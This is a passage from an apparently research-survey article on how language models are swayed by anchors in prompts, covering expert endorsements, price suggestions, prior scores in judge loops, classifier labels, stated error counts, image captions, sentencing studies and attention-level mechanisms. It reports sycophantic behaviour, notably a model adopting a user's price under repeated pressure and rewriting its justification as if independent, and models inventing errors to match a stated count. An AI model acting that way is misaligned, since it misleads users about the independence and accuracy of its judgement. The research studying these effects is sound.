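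The model was clearly not treating the group as evidence. It may have produced the behaviour it had learned to expect from a participant in that famous experiment, or the word "conformity" may have acted as an instruction. Two of Meta's Llama models hardly ever followed the group under either description. These results are a reason to keep the researcher's aim out of the prompt in experiments on expert opinions.

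### Endorsements from students and physicians

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) is the largest experiment here on the rank of the expert. It gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from one dataset of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. Each question appeared in nine versions. One had no endorsement, and the other eight added a line after the question saying that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B. Four people of different rank each endorsed the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another, without giving a reason. For algebra they ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and for law from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel.

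A model can't average its answer to a multiple-choice question with an expert's, so it has to keep its answer or switch. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options, Bayes's rule implies that the model should switch when the expert's accuracy is higher than the model's own probability of being right. For example, if the model is 54% sure of A and a physician who is right 90% of the time chooses B, it should switch to B and be about 83% sure of it.

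Mammen and colleagues illustrate their results with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On the medical dataset MedQA, it answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without an endorsement. The endorsements changed its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Gap between the two |
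|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −10.8 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 20.9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 73.7 |

The model got 92.4% of the questions right when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. Mammen and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to the credibility of the source than to the correctness of the answer. The drop is alarming if someone uses a false endorsement to mislead the model.

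The drop has to be weighed against the gain before it counts as evidence of bias. The endorsement improves the model's overall accuracy as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 0.9 × 92.4 + 0.1 × 18.7, or about 85%, up from the original 54.3%. Each physician in the experiment was right exactly half the time, but the model couldn't discover this because every prompt stood alone, so it had little reason to trust a board-certified physician no more than a coin toss.

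The wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, entropy fell by 0.261. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible answers, so a lower value means greater confidence. A reasonable judge can also become more confident after a wrong endorsement, like the one above who goes from 54% sure of A to 83% sure of B. This is still a practical problem, because users can't rely on low confidence to warn them that the model has followed a bad endorsement.

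The results for students are better evidence of a mistake. When a first-year student endorsed the right answer, the model's accuracy fell, and it fell more than when the student endorsed a wrong one. (Mammen and colleagues describe the change as near zero in their text, but their table gives −0.127.) The model was in effect treating the student's choice as a reason to choose something else, which makes sense only if first-year students do worse than random guessing. At least four other models, including Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B, were also more accurate on MedQA when the student endorsed a wrong answer than when the student endorsed the right one.

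This model also seems to have given some qualified people too little weight. A chief resident has finished medical school and is well into specialist training, so is probably not much less reliable than a physician on exam questions. Yet the gap between right and wrong endorsements was 20.9 points for the resident and 73.7 for the physician. If the resident is right more than 54% of the time, the model should usually have followed the resident as well. This mistake would look like a success in experiments that use only wrong opinions.

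In most of the results, influence rises with rank, as it should if the model is using rank as a rough guide to reliability. However, Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18.9 points on the algebra problems when a high-school student endorsed the right answer, but only 7.9 when an undergraduate did. On the law questions, a third-year student influenced Gemma-3-12B slightly more than a law clerk did.

Mammen and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from each model's output and took the most probable letter as its answer, without letting the model write anything out. This makes the results exactly repeatable, but it also prevents reasoning models from reasoning before they answer. Two of the four reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 25.7% and 27.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, about what random guessing would achieve with four options. The conclusion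 that reasoning models remain susceptible therefore applies to the answers they favour before any reasoning.

The method probably also explains why the effects were largest on the algebra problems, which Mammen and colleagues find surprising in such an objective subject. Without room to calculate, the models got only 18% to 36% of these problems right unaided, so they had little knowledge of their own to judge a professor's answer by.

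The comparison with no endorsement can also mislead. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became 22 points more accurate on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The wrong answer can't have helped it that much, so the added line must have changed something else, such as how often the model gave an answer letter at all. The gap between right and wrong endorsements avoids this problem because the two prompts differ only in the endorsed letter. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's gap rose from 8.9 points with the first-year student to 91.0 with the physician.

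In the sample prompt, the line with the endorsement begins with "Hint". Exam hints are usually meant to help, which gives the model another reason to follow them. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so they were far smaller than today's leading ones.

Even if physicians are highly reliable, a model still has reason to defer less, because the words "board-certified physician" in a prompt may be false. Suppose that the title is genuine in 80% of prompts, that genuine physicians are right 90% of the time, and that everyone else deliberately gives wrong answers. The endorsement is then right 72% of the time. A model that assigned 80% probability to another answer should switch if it treats the title as genuine, but not if it accounts for impostors. How much weight the endorsement deserves therefore depends partly on who can write in the prompt.

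### Suggested prices

In ordinary use, a suggestion often comes from a colleague or client and can't be checked against a single correct answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, studied such a case with two smaller commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a pricing expert, read a description of a product with its costs and other financial details, and recommended a selling price. Across about 350,000 recommendations, they varied the suggested price, its source (an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm), when it appeared and how much information the description contained.

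Both models gave less weight to a suggestion as it became harder to justify economically. This was sensible, even though the weight in the formula above stays the same however far apart the estimates are. The formula assumes that the expert's reliability is known. In practice, an outlandish suggestion is also evidence that the source is unreliable, so it should get less weight.

Claude generally followed credible sources more closely, whether or not the suggestion matched its own recommendation. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered most when the suggested price matched what the model would have recommended anyway. This is almost the reverse of what the formula requires. The average of two identical prices is the same whatever their weights, so a credible source can justify more confidence in that price but not a change to it. The source should matter more when the prices differ, but in those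 cases GPT-5.4 Mini responded mainly to the suggested price itself.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made some of the financial details vague or left out the costs and target profit margins, and the influence of the suggestions stayed largely the same. They treat this as a sign of robustness, but it could also be a sign of error. A model with less information should be less sure of its own price and so rely more on someone else's. If its reliance doesn't change, it may not be accounting for its own uncertainty. Alternatively, the missing details may have had little effect on how well the models could price the product.

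The clearest mistakes came after Claude had made its recommendation, when a follow-up message repeated the suggested price and its source. The message contained no new argument or evidence, and the same opinion from the same person should not count twice. Yet Claude often abandoned its recommendation and adopted the suggested price almost exactly. GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious. Because the follow-up came from the user, Claude's mistake may be partly sycophancy.

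When Claude was asked again to reconsider, and the suggested price was far from its own but still plausible, its answers fell into two groups. Some matched the suggested price exactly, others stayed close to Claude's original recommendation, and very few were in between. Weighing the two prices against each other would usually produce a compromise.

Claude resisted longest against a suggested price of $10, which was below the $12 unit cost. Of the conversations still unresolved after repeated pressure, 87% held out against $10 but only 19% against $160, which Cohen and Hage-Youssef consider equally indefensible. One possible reason is that Claude could reject $10 by comparing it with the unit cost, whereas rejecting $160 takes a judgement about what customers will pay. At less extreme prices the difference almost disappeared, with 3% holding out on the low side and 2% on the high side. When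 Claude changed its price, it also rewrote its justification and presented the new figure as the result of its own analysis, so a manager who read only the final answer would have taken it for an independent second opinion.

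## Earlier scores and labels in AI judging

A second opinion is most useful when the second judge forms it independently. LLM judges often give second opinions in automated systems, but their prompts may already contain the first one. In a revision loop, one model writes a text, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it until the score reaches a pass mark. The program running the loop may include the previous score when it sends the judge a new version. In a labelling pipeline, one model labels every item and another reviews each item with its label attached. When several judges debate, each reads the others' scores before settling on its own.

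### Failing scores in a revision loop

Kapetanovic and colleagues built their main experiment around the revision loop. They had GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, produce 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any text that turned out excellent or poor. Eight models then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

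- **No history:** the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- **Revision only:** the prompt added that the text was a revision.
- **Earlier score:** the prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

Every prior score was a fail because, in a real loop, a text that has passed is not judged again. Each model judged each text 100 times per condition at each of four sampling temperatures. Of the resulting 192,000 attempts, 185,271 gave a usable score.

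The texts never changed, so a lower score could not reflect worse writing. In a real loop, the writer also responds to the feedback, so it is easy to confuse changes in the writing with changes in the judging. For the same reason, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separates the effect of other models' opinions on a revised answer from their effect on its rating.

These are the differences between the third condition and the first:

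| Model | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
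| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though the effect was tiny for two of them. The last two changes in acceptance are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Model size did not predict the effect. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted by a quarter of a point and the other two hardly at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average shift, but its wide interval means the effect varied a lot from text to text.

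A shift in a score changes the verdict only if the score crosses the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell less than a third as far as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell almost twice as far, presumably because more of its scores were close to 4. A text that fails for this reason goes back for another revision with a new failing score attached, so one low score could in principle delay acceptance for several rounds. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only single judgements, so they did not measure whether this happens.

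The effect was weakest for code review, averaging −0.047, against −0.282 for creative writing, −0.322 for summaries and −0.338 for factual answers. A judge's ability to check the work does not by itself explain the small effect for code, because a judge can also check factual answers, which had the largest shift. Temperature made no clear difference.

The scale's upper limit of 5 leaves high scores little room to rise, but it cannot fully explain the downward shift. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text whose average score without any history was between 3.0 and 4.5. Fifty of them still shifted downwards, and the average fall across all 60 was 0.227.

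It is less clear whether the judges were wrong to lower their scores. The prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A recent failing score is some evidence about a revised text, though weak evidence for a judge who can read the text. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that people who rate noisy material sometimes benefit from seeing earlier ratings. They conclude only that the judgements were not independent, which matters in a system that assumes they are.

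### The presence of a score and its value

When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities on a creative text, the model's score moved from 5 to 4 whichever failing score it was shown. An ordinary anchor has a stronger effect the more extreme it is, so a prior score of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. The researchers call the pattern threshold-like because the presence of the earlier evaluation mattered but its value hardly did.

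A reasonable judge could respond the same way to scores of 1.0 and 3.9 if all it took from the prompt was that the last version had failed. A passing score would test this explanation, since it should remove or reverse the effect, but the experiment had no passing scores.

The pattern does not hold for everything GPT-4.1 judges. At the same temperature, the model showed ordinary anchoring on the summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test prompts meant to counter anchoring. The new score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the earlier one. The average was 4.245 with no history. A straight line fitted to the results puts it at about 3.42 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.20 after 3.9, so a very low score had a large effect and a near-pass had almost none.

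In the same probe on three Llama models, Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak version of the threshold pattern, and its average score fell by 0.120. The two larger models gave practically the same scores with and without the earlier evaluation, so they did not show a threshold effect, even though their scores did not depend on the value of the earlier score.

The experiment also cannot isolate the score's contribution to the shift. Subtracting the second condition's result from the third's removes the effect of the word "revision", but the third condition adds the attempt number as well as the score, and changes the layout of the block.

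### Labels from an earlier classifier

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Human reviewers had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, based on the small model Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 wrongly.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the classifier's 222 errors (48 samples) when it saw no earlier label, and 22.97% when the prompt merely called the task a revision. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11.26% (25 samples). The label is the more likely cause of the drop because the revision wording made no noticeable difference, but the layout of the prompt also changed when the label was added.

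GPT-4.1 was poor at correcting the classifier's mistakes even without seeing the label. It made the same mistake on 65.77% of these samples, and on 81.53% when it could see the label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the 219 correctly labelled samples to test whether a wrong label could create new errors. They randomly assigned each sample one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label, it changed its answer on 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it was shown. Random variation between runs would also produce some flips, but it would correct some wrong answers too, and the total number of correct answers fell by 17.

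These tests measure only the harm done by deferring to a label. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 samples in the first group and 167 in the second, or about 49% of the total. The classifier was right on almost the same share. A label from an equally accurate source deserves real weight, unless both sources make the same mistakes. If GPT-4.1 had seen the classifier's actual labels throughout, its accuracy would have improved as long as it got more than 190 of the 219 correctly labelled samples right, or 87%. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed it a correct label, so it is unknown whether it would have passed that threshold.

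A company might use a second judge to choose items for human review as well as to improve accuracy, sending an item to a reviewer whenever the two models disagree. Each time the second model copies the first one's mistake, the models agree and nobody reviews the item. In the first group, showing the label increased the number of repeated mistakes from 146 to 181.

### Two prompts and their own controls

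Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was the chain-of-thought instruction to assess each criterion separately before scoring. The other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision data. Crucially, they ran each version of the prompt both with and without the earlier verdict:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
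| Summary score, no history | 4.245 | 4.458 | 4.500 |
| Summary score, earlier score shown | 3.817 | 3.825 | 4.043 |
| **Shift** | **−0.429** | **−0.633** | **−0.457** |
| Classifier's errors corrected, no label | 21.62% | 36.94% | 29.73% |
| Classifier's errors corrected, wrong label shown | 11.26% | 22.52% | 22.52% |
| **Change in points** | **−10.36** | **−14.42** | **−7.21** |
| Accuracy on the other samples, no label | 76.26% | 68.04% | 74.43% |
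| Accuracy on the other samples, wrong label shown | 68.49% | 62.56% | 74.43% |
| **Change in points** | **−7.76** | **−5.48** | **0.00** |

On the summary, neither addition reduced the shift. Chain of thought increased it by about half, and each extra point in the earlier score now raised the new score by 0.506, nearly twice as much as before.

With the warning, the earlier score still pulled GPT-4.1's score down as far as it had without the warning, from 4.500 to 4.043, a drop of 0.457. The warning also made GPT-4.1 score higher in general, raising its score from 4.245 to 4.500 when there was no earlier score to disregard. If the warning had been tested only with the earlier score in place, 4.043 would have been compared with the plain prompt's 4.245, and the remaining shift would have appeared to be only 0.20, less than half of the original.

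The corrections are even more misleading without a control. The wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's correction rate by 14 points with chain of thought and by 7 with the warning, compared with the same prompts without a label. But both additions also made GPT-4.1 more likely to correct errors when it saw no label, so with either one it corrected 22.52% of the classifier's errors despite seeing the wrong label. This is slightly more than it corrected with the plain prompt and no label, and comparing only those two results would make the anchoring seem to have gone. An operator who cannot remove the label would still welcome twice as many corrections, but the increase does not show that GPT-4.1 judged independently of the label.

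The warning did better on the correctly labelled samples. The estimated loss of accuracy was zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.02 points to a gain of 4.58, a statistically clear improvement over the plain prompt. Seven of 163 correct judgements still flipped to the assigned wrong label, but others changed in the opposite direction. The result for chain of thought was too uncertain to show whether it helped or harmed, though it lowered accuracy on these samples by eight points when no label was present.

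The warning therefore helped on one task and had no effect on another with the same model. The scoring test used only one summary, and the labels came from one company's data, so neither result is a sound basis for choosing a prompt in other settings. Lou and Sun's prompts were also unreliable on forecasts. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier verdicts wherever the workflow allows.

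### Majorities, debates and labels of origin

An earlier verdict can also come from a group. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) told models, falsely, that most people preferred the worse of two answers, then asked them to pick the better one. On one dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 65%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 75% to 19%. Random guessing would give 50%, so Llama 3.3 had largely adopted the supposed majority's choice. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also lost much of its accuracy.

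More recent judges seem to follow such cues less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) told judges that others preferred the worse response, and counted how many more verdicts changed than chance would explain. The excess was 15 per 100 verdicts for one of two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and at most 6 for each of five LLM judges from 2026. The same test had a clearer effect on typed decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of text. In five of eight, it changed more than 5 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, even allowing for the margin of error.

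When judges debate, each one's verdict becomes part of the others' context. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that several kinds of bias increased sharply after the first round of debate and did not come back down in further rounds. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also found that judges seeking a consensus agreed less with human scores. It tested the sharing of scores separately from the roles that the prompts assigned to each judge, and the unequal roles appeared to be a main cause. A drop in quality after a debate is therefore not in itself evidence that the judges anchored on one another's opinions.

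Even a label that contains no verdict can strongly affect an AI judge's decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared two summaries written by the same language model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. The labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the answer they favoured. Under a structured chain-of-thought prompt, the shift was larger in every model and reached 71% in one. The judges could read both summaries, so they did not need to rely on the reasonable expectation that an LLM would write the better one.

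### A stated number of errors

Some prompts reveal part of the answer to the judge. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested this by asking six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had found between three and seven errors in each passage. Some prompts did not say how many errors the passage contained, while others gave the annotator's count, two more or two fewer.

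The high and low numbers were always four apart, so dividing the difference between the reported counts by four gives the anchoring index:

| Model | Difference in reported errors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 | 0.04 |

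Without an error count in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many per passage. When the prompt gave a count that was two too high, the model repeated that count every time.

A user who states an exact number presumably knows it, so a model that reports that many errors could be obeying as much as anchoring, and Yang does not try to separate the two. More seriously, the models added or dropped items to reach the number. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when it had no number. When told there were six, it listed that error, four supposed spacing mistakes and an unnecessary change of article, and still missed the other three real errors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received a low number for another passage, its list shrank from eleven errors to two.

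The numbers appear to have had little effect on the Gemini models, but these models also reported two to three errors too few under every prompt. Their low index may come from a tendency to write short lists rather than from independent judgement.

Including the correct number in a prompt can make an evaluation look better than it is. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number raised the models' average score for reporting the right count, which the prompt had supplied, by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score for making the right corrections, which the prompt revealed very little about, rose by only 0.04.

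Surprisingly, the models listed errors most accurately when the prompt understated how many there were. Yang also scored how well the listed errors matched the annotator's, penalising false alarms more than omissions. All six models scored higher with the low number than with the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.277 without a number, 0.509 with the correct one and 0.559 with the low one. This is probably because a model told to expect only a few errors lists those it is most confident about.

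Such hints already occur in practice. Yang points to MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition in finding mistakes in clinical notes. Each note contained at most one mistake, and the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline included this fact. One entrant's system also passed the location of a suspected mistake from one model to the next as a hint. Unlike the fact in the baseline prompt, this location was a model's guess, and the next model may have trouble rejecting it.

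### Scores written on images

An anchor can appear outside the written prompt. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, captioned 700 street photographs from 14 cities with "Rate this image as X/10", where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models that accept images then rated each photograph's visual appeal from 0 to 10.

All six models shifted their ratings towards the values in the captions. Qwen3-VL-8B copied the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 exactly for every photograph, so its ratings of the photographs contained no information about them. Gemma-4-E4B was the least affected, with an average shift of 0.63 points, against 2.42 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking for a step-by-step analysis first did not remove the effect.

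This caption is an instruction, so a model that obeyed it was not necessarily anchoring. Shalankin therefore tried three other wordings on three of the models: "Score: X/10", "Another person rated this X/10" and simply "X/10". "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest, so attributing a number to somebody evidently does not always make it more persuasive. This may be because "Score" looks like an official result, while an unnamed person's taste in street scenes is poor evidence. The bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B but did influence the other two models.

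Shalankin also reports that the captions had 2.5 times as much influence as severe damage to the image. The figure for damage averages mild compression with heavy blurring, so the comparison understates the effect of the worst damage. The heaviest blur, which made photographs almost unrecognisable, lowered one model's ratings by 2.15 points, about as much as the captions moved them on average (2.09 points).

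### Criminal sentences

Judges in court also hear a number before they decide. In German trials, the prosecutor demands a particular sentence. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, tested whether legal professionals would follow a demand they knew was random.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a study in which judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They had to say whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then pass sentence. Those who had seen the higher demand gave longer sentences.

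The participants might not have believed the statement, so in the next study junior lawyers threw dice to produce the demand. Englich and colleagues had loaded the dice so that the result was always three or nine. The lawyers wrote the number into the questionnaire, and 79% of them later said it was irrelevant to their decision. Yet the average sentence was 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine. The difference of 2.53 months gives an anchoring index of 0.42.

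In the wider series of studies that Englich reviews, experienced judges' sentences were as biased as those of junior lawyers, but the judges were more certain of theirs.

The same review describes an anchor passing from one human judgement to the next. Defence lawyers read about a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. They recommended longer sentences for their own clients after the higher demand, although none reported trying to accommodate it. A separate group of judges and prosecutors then saw the prosecutor's demand together with one of these recommendations. The demand influenced their sentences mostly through the defence lawyer's recommendation, which should have been a check on it.

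Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 93 effects from 29 studies of this kind. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. They found some signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished, which would make both figures too high. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect how strong the effect is.

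In October 2026, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* adapted the dice study for Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. The prompt gave the total of two dice, from 2 to 12, then described the same shoplifting case each time. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The average was 6.248 months after a total of 3 and 6.550 after a total of 9. The difference of 0.302 months gives an index of 0.05 and is about an eighth of the difference among the junior lawyers. With 500 responses for each total, the difference is too consistent to be chance. However, a total of 2 produced a longer sentence than a total of 3, so sentences did not always rise with the total.

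The tests given to Jev and the lawyers differed too much to establish that Jev was eight times as resistant. The lawyers had to compare the prosecutor's demand with the sentence they thought right, while Jev's number came from an unrelated fact about some dice. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that in people too, incidental numbers have weaker effects or none.

The way Jev answers also limits how far its average can move. Jev gives a probability for each level of the scale instead of naming one sentence, and the researchers calculated the average from these probabilities. Its average confidence was no higher than 17.6% for any dice total, so the probabilities were generally widely spread. An average of widely spread probabilities tends to stay near the middle of the scale, here six months, whatever the anchor. TypeSafe itself warns against reading exact values from such scores. A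 closer replication would present the dice total as the prosecutor's demand and first ask Jev whether it was too high or too low.

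## How an anchor acts inside a model

### From a token in the prompt to the answer

A dice total, an earlier score and an expert's forecast all reach a language model as tokens in its context. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process those tokens in a series of layers. Suppose that the prompt includes Tom's guess of 60°F and the model is about to write its own forecast:

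1. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its activation, which every layer then updates.
2. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between tokens. At the position where the model is about to write, a head calculates a weight for every token so far, including "60". The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the activation at that position.
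3. A feed-forward network in the same layer transforms the activation at each position separately.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into the scores that determine the next token's probabilities.

If the information from Tom's guess raises the score of "60" by 1, the odds of "60" against any other token rise by a factor of about 2.7 (at a sampling temperature of 1).

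None of these steps marks an opinion as something to exclude. A model can learn in training to give irrelevant remarks little weight, but it has no mechanism that sets their influence to zero. It processes an instruction to ignore Tom through the same steps as his guess.

A token becomes more likely in a model's answer just by appearing in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They put a sentence or a single random word before a simple question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even a random word like "Promotion" became a more probable answer. Such words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

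Entrainment probably strengthens an anchor whoever it comes from. But it makes the model more likely to repeat the exact number, so it explains copying better than a compromise such as a forecast of 64 after Tom's 60.

For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. After a misleading sentence, the wrong city ranked about 38th on average among all possible next tokens. Switching off the 36 heads lowered the city to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without the sentence, and hardly affected the model's other abilities.

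Other types of fact involved different sets of heads, with some overlap. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines whether these sets are separate mechanisms. If they are, reducing entrainment may require a new search for each type of fact. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models, and it weakened as the models got larger.

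### Confidence before the anchor appears

The same anchor moves some answers much more than others. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence predicts how far its answer moves. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Llama and Qwen families each supplied a base model (trained only to predict text), an instruction-tuned model, and a distilled model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

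The 50 questions came from an archive of human anchoring experiments. One asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, sometimes after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" or the same sentence with 79. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability the model gave each of nine possible answers, from 64 to 79. They defined confidence as the highest of the nine probabilities when the prompt contained no anchor. To measure the anchor's effect, they added up the absolute changes in the nine probabilities and halved the total, which gives the share of probability that moved between answers.

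The anchor had less effect on more confident models. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a drop of about 0.04 in the share of probability that moved. Once confidence was taken into account, whether the model's answer was right made no detectable difference (p = 0.48).

Some of this may be arithmetic. Suppose that an anchor multiplies the odds of one answer by five. If all nine answers start out equally likely, the anchored one rises from 11% to 38%. If the model gives one answer 90% and the other eight share the rest equally, the same multiplier raises an anchored answer among those eight only from 1.25% to 6%. This holds whether or not the 90% answer is correct. Owusu and Feldman did not investigate the mechanism, so this is only one possible explanation.

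They also report that confidence predicts resistance better after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. When they pooled the two base models, confidence had almost no relation to the shift (a slope of −0.012), while the slopes for the instruction-tuned and distilled models were about −0.084 and −0.066. However, the relation was present within each base model, though only marginally significant in Qwen. In Llama, the slope was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning (−0.055 and −0.053). The pooled relation may therefore be weak mainly because the two base models' confidence levels were not comparable.

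High anchors had a stronger effect than low ones, especially at medium confidence. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the average estimate on 78% to 86% of the questions. Low anchors lowered it on only 64% of the questions for Llama and 50% for Qwen, and 50% is no better than chance. With low anchors, the slot-machine sentence may have changed the answer without pulling it toward the anchor.

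These results suggest that users could treat low confidence as a sign that an answer is easy to sway. But they would have to measure confidence before the anchor appears, since a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer can make a model more confident. If the pattern also holds for expert opinions, a model that is confident in a wrong answer will resist correction by an expert.

### The connections that carry the signal

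In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, published in June 2026, the same two researchers and Sarah Wiegreffe looked for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 questions from the same archive into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. The anchor again appeared in a sentence about a slot machine, and the control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number.

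They needed a single number to trace, and chose the difference between two of the model's scores:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

If the scores are 5 and 3 in the control prompt and 4.5 and 3.5 after the anchor, *m* falls from 2 to 1. The correct option may still score higher, but by less. The average fall ranged from 0.12 for the base Llama model after low anchors to 7.10 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model after high anchors.

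A transformer contains a very large number of connections, through which the output of one component feeds into another. Owusu and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection from two quantities: how much its signal differed between the control and anchored prompts, and how sensitive *m* was to that signal. They then tested the ranking. They ran the control prompt, kept the highest-ranked connections as they were, and replaced all the other signals with those from the anchored prompt. If the selected connections carry the anchor's influence, *m* should stay close to its control value:

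share recovered = (m with selected connections − m with none) ÷ (m in the control prompt − m with none)

Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method recovered 92% to 97% of the gap. Ranking whole components instead of connections recovered only 36% to 71%, and choosing connections at random recovered about a quarter to a third. An anchor's influence therefore seems to depend more on particular routes through the network than on a few "biased" components. Most of the selected connections ran between attention heads, but links between attention heads and feed-forward networks made up a far larger share of the selected connections than of the network as a whole.

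High and low anchors acted through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were shared, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

The routes transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In the base Qwen model, the model's own top 5% of connections for low anchors recovered 92% of the gap, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%. Routes for high anchors usually transferred better. A repair designed for a base model would therefore need retesting after post-training.

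The multiple-choice format may have shaped these results. The anchor is also one of the options, so some of the signal may come from the model matching the two numbers. With nine options, both anchors moved the instruction-tuned Qwen model in the expected direction on 66% of the questions, but with two options this happened on only 2%.

### The SynAnchors experiments

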